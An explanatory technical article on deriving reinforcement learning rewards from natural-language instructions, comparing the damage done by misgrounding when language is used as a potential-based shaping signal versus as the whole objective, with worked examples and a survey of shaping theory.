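# What misread instructions cost a reinforcement learning agent: language as a shaping signal versus language as the objective

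## Two ways to use an instruction, and what it means to misread one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that controls a robot or a game character, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Programmers traditionally wrote a formula to calculate the score. Many now derive it, wholly or partly, from an instruction in ordinary language, such as "fetch the red cup". A model must then judge which situations fulfil the instruction, and such models make mistakes. How much a mistake harms the agent's learning depends on how the agent uses the instruction.

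### States, rewards and policies

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For a robot arm, the state is the positions of its joints and of the objects on the table. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in that state. Taking an action a in state s leads to a next state s', which sometimes depends partly on chance.

The *reward* is the number that the agent receives for a single step, written R(s, a, s'). Many tasks have a *sparse reward*, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) defines as one for a step into a small set of goal states and zero for every other step. Such a reward is easy to write down but hard to learn from, because until the agent happens to reach the goal, it receives zero for every attempt, whether it came close or wandered aimlessly.

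The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one attempt from start to finish), with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 contributes 1 to the return if it arrives on the first step, 0.9 on the second and about 0.35 on the eleventh. The shorter of two routes to the same reward therefore has the higher return.

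A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, calculated from the reward the agent actually receives. The designer usually has a purpose in mind, and *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) explains that the designer must choose the reward so that the policy which maximises it also achieves that purpose. When that policy does not achieve the purpose, researchers call the problem reward misspecification.

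### How a model scores behaviour against words

A *grounder* is a model that scores how well a state, or a stretch of behaviour, fulfils an instruction. The name comes from "grounding", which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) explains as learning the correspondence between language and features of the environment. Below, g(s, ℓ) is the score that a grounder gives to state s under instruction ℓ.

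One way to build a grounder is to train a classifier on examples. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that follow instructions, describes a system called LOReL that learns from recorded demonstrations. Given the initial state, the current state and the instruction, LOReL predicts whether the behaviour between the two states satisfies the instruction. Bahdanau and colleagues (2019) needed only pairs of instructions and goal states. Luketina and colleagues explain that the Bahdanau classifier learns to separate goal states from states the agent visits, while the agent earns reward for reaching states the classifier cannot distinguish from goals. The method assumes that the visited states are not goals, which becomes less true as the agent improves.

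Embedding similarity dispenses with a classifier for the task. One network turns the camera image into a list of numbers, a vector **v**, and another turns the instruction into a vector **l**. Training on large collections of captioned pictures pulls the vectors of matching images and texts together. The score is then the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**v**, **l**) = **v** · **l** / (‖**v**‖ ‖**l**‖)

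Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (2025) uses the cosine similarity between each video frame and the instruction as the reward at each time step. CLIP is the best-known *vision-language model* (VLM), a model trained on images and text together.

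Newer VLMs also produce text, so a designer can ask them for a judgment, which may be a yes or no, a grade, or a choice between two images. Lee and colleagues ask for a grade from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (a final state that meets every requirement). Müller and Kudenko show a VLM two images, ask which is closer to the goal, and train a small network on the answers to give the preferred images higher scores. The wording of the question and the way the answer is extracted both matter a good deal. *VLAW* (2026), a paper on improving robot policies with a learned simulator, reports that a VLM asked for a plain yes or no declared success too readily. The researchers instead used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" and accepted only values above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled trajectories, this stricter rule produced far fewer false successes.

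Lee and colleagues tested 22 VLMs as graders on 2,831 robot episodes with grades that people had verified. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, missed the correct grade by 0.69 of a level on average, and the weakest by 1.61. An 8-billion-parameter model that the team had trained on about 45,000 graded episodes did slightly better than GPT-5 mini, at 0.67. Accuracy also varied widely between collections of robot recordings. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 on one and by 1.37 on another. A designer who has checked a grounder in one setting therefore knows rather little about how accurate it will be in another.

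### Shaping signal or objective

The distinction between two roles for language goes back at least to the survey by Luketina and colleagues. They separated *language-conditional* reinforcement learning, in which language is part of the task itself, from *language-assisted* reinforcement learning, in which language helps the agent learn a task it could also solve without language. Rewards derived from instructions can serve either role. Some researchers induce the whole reward function from instructions because the environment doesn't supply a reward when the agent needs one. Others have a sparse environment reward and use instructions to generate auxiliary rewards. Luketina and colleagues discuss both under the language-conditional heading, but note that the auxiliary kind is closer to language-assisted learning.

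Written as formulas, the difference is plain. An agent that uses language as a shaping signal maximises the return from

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s'),

where R is the *base reward*, which defines the task independently of the grounder, and F is an extra term computed from the grounder's scores. An agent with a *language-defined objective* maximises the return from

R'(s, a, s') = g(s', ℓ),

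with no base reward behind it.

A grounder can serve in either role, and the survey by Yao and colleagues has an example of each. ZSRM derives the entire reward from the CLIP similarity between a camera image and the text of the goal. PixL2R scores how well a trajectory matches a command and adds a signal based on that score to the environment's existing reward. The survey puts both under "language for state evaluation" and sorts them by how often the reward is informative (sparse or dense). That is a sensible way to organise work on learning speed, but it obscures whether the language score is the whole reward or only part of it, which matters when the score is wrong.

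When an agent maximises a correct base reward plus a language signal that leaves the set of best policies unchanged, an error by the grounder can change how long the agent takes to learn but not which policies are best. If the agent maximises the grounder's score alone, the same error can make a policy best even if it does not carry out the instruction. Müller and Kudenko use the first case to justify small, cheap VLMs, arguing that less accurate labels only shrink the saving in training steps and do not put the learned policy at risk.

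In general, an added signal is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it has the form that Ng, Harada and Russell identified in 1999 as potential-based shaping. Even then, the guarantee covers only where learning should end. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) stress in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, it doesn't guarantee fast learning or safe behaviour along the way.

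The most important condition is that the base reward be correct. This is easy to meet in a simulator, since the program tracks which cup the gripper is holding. On a physical robot, somebody has to label each attempt by hand or write a detector for success, and Lee and colleagues describe the labelling as labour-intensive and the hand-made rewards as brittle. Avoiding that work is the main reason for using a VLM. So the designer who most wants a language-defined objective often has no base reward, and may be unable to follow the advice to "use language only for shaping". Using a second VLM as the base reward does not help, because its errors would then define the task.

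### Misgrounding and bad instructions

*Misgrounding* occurs when the words are clear but the grounder links them to the wrong states. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, call the error a *false positive* when a trajectory that does not satisfy the instruction earns reward, and a *false negative* when a correct trajectory earns none.

A vague or ill-chosen instruction is a different fault, and a better grounder will not fix it. In the simulated kitchen that Müller and Kudenko used, one task concerned the "top burner". They corrected the description to name the top left burner because the original did not clearly define the goal. No model could have identified the intended burner from the words alone. They also lengthened the description of a light-switch task to say that the switch was on a panel above the stove. That case is harder to classify, but a person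 looking around the kitchen would probably have found the switch without the hint, which suggests that the extra words compensated for a weakness in the model. As a workable test, a wrong score is misgrounding if a competent reader, shown the same scene, would know which outcome the speaker wanted.

The simplest kind of misreading is confusing one object with another. Huang and colleagues give the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". The sentences share almost all their words, so their cosine similarity may be high even though they call for different outcomes.

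Negation also causes errors. The same team took trajectories that matched their instructions, negated the instructions with "do not", and found that the similarity scores stayed high. The grounders in that test were small, built on CLIP and a video version of it, but other VLMs show the same weakness. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested VLMs on 79,000 examples and found that they often performed at chance level. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, put 7,379 two-choice questions to 20 VLMs and found that performance dropped substantially when the questions contained a negation. Performance first fell and then rose with model size, so the largest models may make this mistake less often than the averages suggest.

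The remaining example is an instruction whose order matters, such as a safety rule that requires a worker to "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance". Huang and colleagues note that a similarity score can be high when both actions are present, even if they happen in the wrong order. They tested this by joining two trajectories and their two instructions, then swapping the order on one side only. The mismatched pairs again received high scores.

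Current models can misgrade behaviour even when the request is ordinary and plainly worded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* by holding the behaviour fixed and changing only the phrasing. They collected 2,390 robot trajectories and 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions, and discarded a paraphrase if any of three language models judged that its meaning differed. In their opening example, a VLM gave a trajectory 1 out of 5 under one wording of a request to put a radish in a pink bowl, and 5 out of 5 under another. Since the behaviour and the request were the same, at least one of the grades had to be wrong.

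The main measure is the share of trajectories that received both a failing grade (1 or 2) and a passing grade (4 or 5) across their paraphrases. When the rewording turned a description of an action into a description of the resulting state, or the reverse, the share was 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% for GPT-5.1, 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 9% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained to grade robots. These figures count a trajectory if any of its paraphrases disagree, so they overstate how often a single rewording changes the verdict. When each paraphrase was compared separately with the original wording, the verdict flipped in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Consistent grades can also be inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most consistent general-purpose model on changes of vocabulary, but its grades were still off by a full level on average.

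### The red cup and the orange cup

A request for a red cup is a stock example in this field; Yao and colleagues use one to show how a person with no training might address a robot. A stripped-down version is enough to work out what a misreading does. The instruction is "fetch the red cup". From the start, the agent can take either of two paths:

- start → b1 → orange cup (2 steps)
- start → a1 → a2 → red cup (3 steps)

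Moves go one way, so an agent that has stepped to b1 cannot turn back. Reaching either cup ends the episode, so the agent cannot pick up the orange cup first and then correct the mistake. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. The true reward is 1 for reaching the red cup and 0 for every other step, including reaching the orange cup.

The grounder in this example mistakes orange for red and scores the orange cup as fulfilling the instruction. The instruction is unambiguous, since there is exactly one red cup and anyone with normal colour vision could identify it. The error is a false positive on the closer cup. One agent receives the true reward plus a shaping signal from this grounder, while another receives only the grounder's score.

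## Theory of shaping: why a wrong signal leaves the best policy unchanged

For the agent that receives the true reward plus a shaping signal, fetching the red cup can remain the best policy however badly the grounder confuses the two colours, provided the signal is potential-based. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified this form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, after other researchers had seen extra rewards go wrong. In a 1998 case, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without arriving. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes this failure as the motivation for Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem.

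### The theorem and its proof

The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state, to express how promising the state is. The shaping reward for a step from s to s' is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent earns something for entering a promising state and pays for leaving it. Over an episode of N steps through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

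[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂) and to every potential in between. Mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*, and all that remains of it is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero because γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task ends, the designer has to set the potential of the last state to zero. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent cannot influence it because it depends only on where the episode began.

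Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount. This holds even when outcomes are random, because the terms cancel on each trajectory and so also on average. The shaping signal leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged, not just the best one, along with the gaps between their returns, so any given policy has the same regret with and without the signal.

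The argument also holds from the middle of an episode. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Shaping changes it to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so the best action does not change.

The proof does not require Φ to be accurate. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* calls the potential function "arbitrary" in its abstract. Φ could consist of random numbers or rank the states in reverse order. The proof requires only that the number shaping adds when the agent enters a state equal the number it subtracts when the agent leaves.

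Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other form of added reward will make a worse policy look best in some environment, apart from harmless changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. Bahrpeyma notes that the potential form is necessary only when the designer can assume nothing about how the environment behaves. A plain bonus may do no harm in a particular task, but someone has to show that for that task.

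### The orange cup with a wrong potential

Suppose the grounder gives a potential of 0.9 to b1, the state one step from the orange cup, and 0 to every other state. The two paths then earn the following.

| Path | True return | Shaping, step by step | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → b1 → orange | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, then 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.81 | 0 |
| start → a1 → a2 → red | 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.81 |

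The agent gains 0.81 for moving towards the wrong cup and loses 0.81 when it picks that cup up. If the potential at b1 were 1,000, the agent would gain 900 and then lose 900. In both cases, the return for choosing red is 0.81 higher.

The agent loses time finding this out. *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The *learning rate* α sets how far the estimate moves. With α = 1, this sum replaces the old estimate.

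Suppose all estimates start at 0, α = 1, and the agent breaks the first tie in favour of b1. The estimate for moving to b1 becomes 0.81, because the update does not yet include the penalty for leaving b1. One step later the agent picks up the orange cup, and the estimate for that action becomes −0.9. In the second episode the agent heads for the orange cup again, because 0.81 is greater than 0. The update then gives 0.81 + 0.9 × (−0.9) = 0, so the agent no longer prefers the move to b1. Without the shaping signal, the two paths would already have had equal estimates after the first trip, so the misgrounding has added one trip of two steps.

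That case is unusually favourable. Designers rarely use a learning rate of 1, because it makes the estimates fluctuate whenever the environment involves chance. With α = 0.1, the estimate for moving to b1 climbs to about 0.31 over the first nine trips and then falls towards 0 without reaching it, while the estimate for the untried red path stays at exactly 0. An agent that always picks the highest estimate would therefore fetch the orange cup for ever, even though the theorem holds and red is still the best policy.

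The agent can recover by exploring. If it chooses at random one time in ten, it will try the red path about once in twenty episodes. If those attempts are evenly spaced, red overtakes orange at about the eightieth episode. With no shaping signal, the agent would break ties at random and go to each cup half the time, and red would overtake orange after about six episodes. The same wrong number at b1 can delay the agent by one episode or by more than seventy, depending on a setting that is not part of the theorem.

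### Why a wrong potential acts like a wrong first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what shaping does to such a learner by comparing two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its initial estimates are higher than the first learner's by Φ(s) in each state s.

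The first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a),

where r is the base reward and max Q(s', ·) is the best estimate in the next state. For the second learner, whose estimates are Q + Φ, the error is

r + γ[max Q(s', ·) + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

These are the same terms in a different order, so both learners make the same correction at every step, and their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). Because that difference is the same for all actions within any one state, an agent that chooses by comparing its estimates behaves the same either way. This holds whether the agent always takes the highest estimate, occasionally picks at random, or uses the common "softmax" rule, which favours higher estimates without always choosing the highest.

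In the cup example, the second learner starts with an estimate of 0.9 for b1 and receives no signal from the grounder after that. On the first trip, the estimate for the start state becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate for b1 drops to 0 when the trip ends at the orange cup with no reward. On the second trip, the estimate for the start state also drops to 0. The misreading sets the learner's initial estimate, and experience of the base reward overwrites it. The shaped agent behaves the same way on every trip.

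Initial estimates that are too low can slow learning much more than estimates that are too high. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. In these tasks, search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low, but it grows only polynomially if they are too high and the environment is deterministic. This is because the agent tries the actions it overestimates and corrects its estimates, but avoids the actions it underestimates and so doesn't get the evidence it needs to correct them.

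In shaping, a grounder that undervalues the right route can do more damage than one that overvalues a wrong route, as a false negative on the way to the red cup shows. Suppose the grounder gives a1 a potential of −0.9 (cosine similarity can be negative) and every other state 0. With α = 1, a first trip along the red path earns the true reward at the end, but it also sets the estimate for moving to a1 at −0.81. The estimate for the orange path is 0, so an agent without exploration never returns to the red path, even though it has already held the red cup once. The endless orange trips at α = 0.1 had a similar cause, because the estimate for the red path began at 0, well under its true value of 0.81.

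The equivalence also applies to the ideal potential, which Ng and colleagues suggested setting to the best return obtainable from each state. In the example, Φ is 0.81 at the start, 0.9 at a1, 1 at a2 and 0 at b1. The step to b1 then gives an immediate shaping reward of −0.81, and the step to a1 gives 0. The agent therefore learns from a single step what it would otherwise learn over several episodes, as value estimates propagate back from the cup.

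Wiewiora's proof covers learners that store a separate estimate for each state and action. He notes that it extends to related algorithms such as Sarsa, which updates from the action the agent takes next. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the result holds for large neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the estimates.

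### Terminal states need a potential of zero

In tasks that end, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) points out that the final state depends on the agent's actions. If final states keep different potentials, the shift is no longer the same for every policy.

His counterexample has two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. An agent entering from a state with potential 0 receives a shaped reward of 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Almost all discount factors used in practice are far higher than that.

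The same thing can happen with the cups. If the designer leaves a potential of 1.2 on the orange cup and 0 on the red one, the orange path returns 0.9² × 1.2 = 0.972. The red path still returns 0.81, so the agent that maximises its shaped return now fetches the wrong cup. The potential at b1 cancels as before. A grounder with a maximum score of 1 could only produce a tie. But if the red path were one step longer, its return would fall to 0.729, and an orange score of 1 would be enough to make the agent choose the orange cup.

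Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The agent then loses, on the last step, whatever shaping reward it gained along the way. He had earlier proposed a simpler rule, giving no shaping reward on the final step, but found that it fails. In the cup example, that rule would let the agent keep the 0.81 it received for reaching b1, which is enough to tie the orange path with the red one. A potential of 1.2 at b1 would put the orange path ahead, at 1.08.

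The rule also applies to time limits. If the program stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, the state where it stops counts as final for that episode, even if the agent often passes through that state at other times. The state can keep its usual potential at those other times.

This condition is awkward for a language grounder. A model that compares images with an instruction tends to give its highest score to a picture of the finished task, but the designer has to replace that score with zero, so all the useful guidance must come from earlier states. A grade given only to completed episodes, such as the 1-to-5 grades that Lee and colleagues collected, cannot guide the agent as a potential, because its only non-zero values would fall where the rule requires zeros.

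### Potentials that change during training

Ng and colleagues assumed a potential that stays fixed. A potential learned from a vision-language model's answers may change as the model supplies more of them. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to such cases in 2012. If Φ_k is the potential in force at step k, the shaping reward has to be

F_k(s, a, s') = γΦ_{k+1}(s') − Φ_k(s).

The agent uses the version of the potential that is current when it is in each state. The credit for arriving in a state and the deduction for leaving it one step later therefore use the same version, and the sum telescopes as before. The potential must remain bounded, and the final state still needs a potential that the agent's actions cannot affect. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that initial estimates cannot reproduce a changing potential, so Wiewiora's equivalence does not apply. A grounder that keeps revising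 its scores can keep introducing new errors, whereas a fixed grounder has its whole effect at the start.

The shaping rewards are easy to compute incorrectly. Suppose the program uses a potential of 0.9 when the agent reaches b1, then queries the grounder again and uses 0.5 when the agent leaves. The agent gains 0.81 and loses only 0.45, so the orange path keeps 0.36 that should have cancelled. A grounder that returns different scores for the same input could cause this mismatch even without retraining. Storing each score and using it for both steps avoids the problem.

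Many algorithms also store old experiences and learn from them repeatedly, which is called *replay*. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of handling a stored step after the potential has changed. Updating only the arrival term prevents the potentials from cancelling, so the guarantee no longer holds. Recomputing both terms from the current potential is sound at that moment, because this is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. The learner then faces a new shaped problem each time the potential changes, and the theorem does not establish how well it will cope with these changes.

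Bahrpeyma adds that the guarantee may not hold for the original task when the potential depends on the learner's internal quantities, such as its current value estimates. In that case, the guarantee applies to a larger decision problem that includes those quantities.

### Scores that depend on what happened earlier

Some instructions, such as the machinery rule, prescribe an order of events that a picture of the final scene may not show. When a grounder scores a stretch of video, its score depends on the history, but the original theorem covers only scores that depend on the state alone.

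*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on arbitrary variables, including everything the agent has done so far. The discounted shaping rewards from step t onwards telescope to γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t, and the expected value of this difference must not depend on the action the agent takes at step t. A potential that scores the history so far meets this condition if it is zero at the end, because the action at step t cannot change what has already happened.

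They also showed how to convert an ordinary bonus into this form. The agent receives the bonus as usual, and on the last step the program subtracts all the bonuses given so far, scaled up to offset the discounting. If the agent receives a bonus of 0.9 for stepping to b1, the program divides it by the discount factor of 0.9 and subtracts the result, 1, on the next step. Discounted to the start, that subtraction is worth 0.9, which cancels the bonus. The method, PBIM, requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes later. A grounder that scores a finished episode and then distributes the score over the earlier steps would violate this requirement.

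PBIM and a more general version, GRM, kept the agent from settling on a worse policy in two small simulated environments and sometimes sped up training. GRM can take each bonus back after a chosen delay instead of waiting until the end of the episode.

A follow-up paper, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports less encouraging results on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with long episodes and very sparse rewards. The bonus rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and had nothing to do with language. In a single run with PBIM, the agent never earned any of the game's own reward, because the penalty that cancels each bonus grows with the delay. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus from the first step comes back as a penalty about 23,000 times as large. GRM did best when it took each bonus back after one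 step, but over ten runs it still scored significantly below the uncorrected bonus, which doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

Their replacement, ADOPS, uses the agent's own estimates of the base return and adjusts a bonus only if it would make a worse action look preferable or a best action look inferior. It does not require the bonuses to cancel. A variant that phases in the correction during training beat the uncorrected bonus over 20 runs (p = 0.038).

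The converse proved in 1999 concerns forms of shaping that are safe in every environment without further knowledge. ADOPS does not contradict it, because ADOPS gains such knowledge by estimating values as the agent learns. Its guarantee therefore rests on more assumptions. The estimates must be good enough, and training must not settle on a policy that a small change would clearly improve. The estimates are worst early in training, when a misgrounding has the most influence.

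### A failed attempt to convert arbitrary advice

People often find it easier to judge an action, as in "turning left here fits the instruction", than to assign a potential to every state. A grounder can produce such judgments too. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such advice into potential-based shaping. Their method looks potential-based, but it can still change the best policy.

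The method worked backwards from the advice to a potential. Let A(s, a) be the reward that the adviser would give for action a in state s. The agent learns a second set of value estimates, Φ(s, a), using −A as the reward. Once these estimates are accurate, they satisfy Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s', a') on average, where a' is the next action. Rearranging gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The left side is a difference of potentials and the right side is the advice, so the agent appears to receive arbitrary advice in a safe form.

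Because the potential now depends on the action, telescoping shifts the value of each action by −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state and so change which one looks best. To choose correctly, the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that the shift equalled the initial potential, Φ₀, and that starting every potential at zero would therefore make the correction unnecessary.

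Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020). The shift equals the current potential, Φ_t, so the initial potential is the right correction only for the first action. The error had not shown up in the original experiments because they used helpful advice.

Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice in a four-square grid, where the adviser rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. With the original method, the agent never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration at the start. Adding back the current potential fixed this, and the agent found the shortest path despite the bad advice. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. The potentials had changed since they were used to shape earlier rewards, so adding back the latest value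 over-corrected for them and discouraged the moves the adviser recommended.

Their alternative, PIES, does not change the reward. The agent learns the true values and the adviser's values separately, and the advice influences only its choice of action. The weight on the advice falls steadily to zero, after which the agent chooses actions using only the true values. Agents using PIES coped with bad advice and learned faster with good advice.

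This result has limited implications for language because the researchers chose how quickly the advice should fade according to its quality. In the four-square grid, bad advice worked best when it faded over 5 episodes and good advice when it faded over 50. A designer who knew how good the grounder was could do the same, but would have less need for protection against its errors. In Montezuma's Revenge, where Forbes and colleagues applied the same fading schedule to the exploration bonus, performance fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and did not recover.

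### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem compares policies by their returns, so it does not guarantee fast learning or safe behaviour, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar warn against expecting either from it. According to a Brown University course (2024), a terrible shaping function does limited damage because the best policy stays the same. That limit applies to the policy at the end of successful learning. The number of wasted episodes can grow without limit, as it does for the greedy agent with the orange cup, and real training stops when the budget runs out. An agent stopped at episode 60 of the slower example would keep fetching the orange cup, with the full regret of 0.81.

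There is less theory about when shaping helps, and Bahrpeyma lists only a few partial results. Laud and DeJong showed in 2003 that learning can be much faster when shaping reduces the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. Gupta and colleagues proved in 2022 that particular shaping rewards reduce the experience needed by one family of exploration methods. Both results depend on the quality of the signal, which misgrounding puts in doubt.

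Practice departs further from the theorem in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates the values. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025, as Bahrpeyma recounts, that adding the same constant to every potential measurably changed how well shaping worked in this setting, although it should make no difference because it shifts every policy's return equally. If a constant that carries no information about the task can alter the speed of learning, the effect of a misgrounding on learning time has to be measured in experiments.

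## Theory of misspecified goals: when a wrong reading changes the best policy

An agent that receives only the grounder's score has no other reward to correct a misreading. In the cup example, suppose the grounder gives a score of 1 for holding the orange cup, 0.8 for holding the red one, and 0 for every state on the way. The speaker still wants the red cup, so the true returns are the same as before, but the agent never observes them.

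| Path | Return from the grounder's score | True return |
|---|---|---|
| start → b1 → orange | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 |
| start → a1 → a2 → red | 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648 | 0.81 |

The best policy under this reward fetches the orange cup. Its regret is 0.81 per episode, the full return available. More training does not help, because a Q-learner's estimates for the two paths converge to 0.9 and 0.648, the correct values for the reward it receives. Over 1,000 episodes the agent loses 810 in true return, whereas the shaped agent in the slow example eventually switched to the red cup.

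When the goal is wrong, a badly trained agent can do better than a well-trained one. Exploration rescued the shaped agent, but here it does damage. Suppose the agent happens to start with the red path and, with a learning rate of 1, repeats it until its estimate reaches 0.648. If it never explores, it will keep fetching the red cup and have no regret. But suppose it makes two exploratory trips to the orange cup. The first sets the estimate for picking up that cup to 1, and the second sets the estimate for the orange path at the start to 0.9, so the agent prefers orange from then on.

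### Errors that do no harm

Many reward errors don't change the best policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identified which changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged. Two are familiar from the theory of shaping: adding a potential-based term and multiplying all rewards by the same positive number. If a grounder gave the red cup 0.3 instead of 1 and everything else the correct 0, the agent would still learn to fetch the red cup.

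Moving reward between the possible results of a single action is also harmless, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Suppose closing the gripper leaves the cup upright half the time and tilted half the time, and the grounder scores upright cups 0.3 too low and tilted cups 0.3 too high. The errors cancel on average, so the action keeps its value.

This cancellation depends on the odds of each outcome. If the real gripper tilts the cup 80% of the time, the grounder overrates the action by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward can be equivalent to the true one in the training environment and still have any average value in a second environment, for every action whose odds differ between the two. Their proof lets the reward depend on the starting state and the action as well as the result, which is more freedom than a grounder has if it sees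 only the resulting picture. Even so, a designer can't assume that a grounder that produces the right behaviour in a simulator will also produce it on the robot.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. Keeping only the best policies the same requires less. It must be possible to assign a number ψ(s) to each state, with ψ = 0 once the episode has ended, so that for every action

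average of [new reward + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were best under the true reward and for no others.

To apply the test to the cup example, suppose the grounder scores the red cup 0.8 and the orange cup g. States a2, a1 and b1 each offer only one action, which must be the best one, so equality gives ψ(a2) = 0.8, ψ(a1) = 0.72 and ψ(b1) = g. At the start, the best action is the step to a1, which gives ψ(start) = 0.648. The step to b1 must give less, so 0.9g < 0.648, or g < 0.72.

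Any orange score below 0.72 is therefore a harmless false positive. At 0.75, the grounder still correctly rates the red cup higher, but the score is harmful because the orange cup is one step closer and its path returns 0.675. A designer who tested whether this grounder could pick the cup that fits the instruction from pictures of both would find no fault with it.

Adding the same constant c to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, because it raises every return by c/(1 − γ). But it can change the best policy in the many tasks where the agent decides when to finish. Suppose the agent may also wait at the start, and the grounder gives 0.2 to every ordinary state, 1 to the red cup and 0 to the orange cup. Fetching the red cup ends the task with a return of 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.81 = 1.19, while waiting forever returns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the best policy is never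 to fetch anything. A grounder that compares pictures with text will seldom give an irrelevant picture exactly 0, so this is a practical concern when its score is given as the reward at every step.

When outcomes depend on chance, a reward can rank them correctly and still make the wrong action best. Suppose one action always leaves the cup half lifted, which is truly worth 0.4, and another lifts it completely half the time and fails otherwise, which is worth 0.5 on average. If the grounder scores a half-lifted cup at 0.6, it still ranks the three outcomes correctly, but the first action now has the higher expected reward. Skalse and colleagues note that even error-free comparisons have this weakness, because they reveal only an order. The comparisons that Müller and Kudenko collect are therefore safer for building a potential than for use as a reward.

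### How small the error has to be

If the score is close to the true reward everywhere, the agent's regret has a limit. Let V(π) be the true return of a policy π and V̂(π) its return from the grounder's score. Suppose the two rewards differ by at most ε on every possible step. Over an episode the difference adds up to at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ),

so V(π) and V̂(π) are never further apart than that. Now let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the best one under the grounder's score. The regret splits into three parts:

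V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The first and last brackets are each at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle one is zero or negative, because π̂ is the best policy under the score. Hence

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

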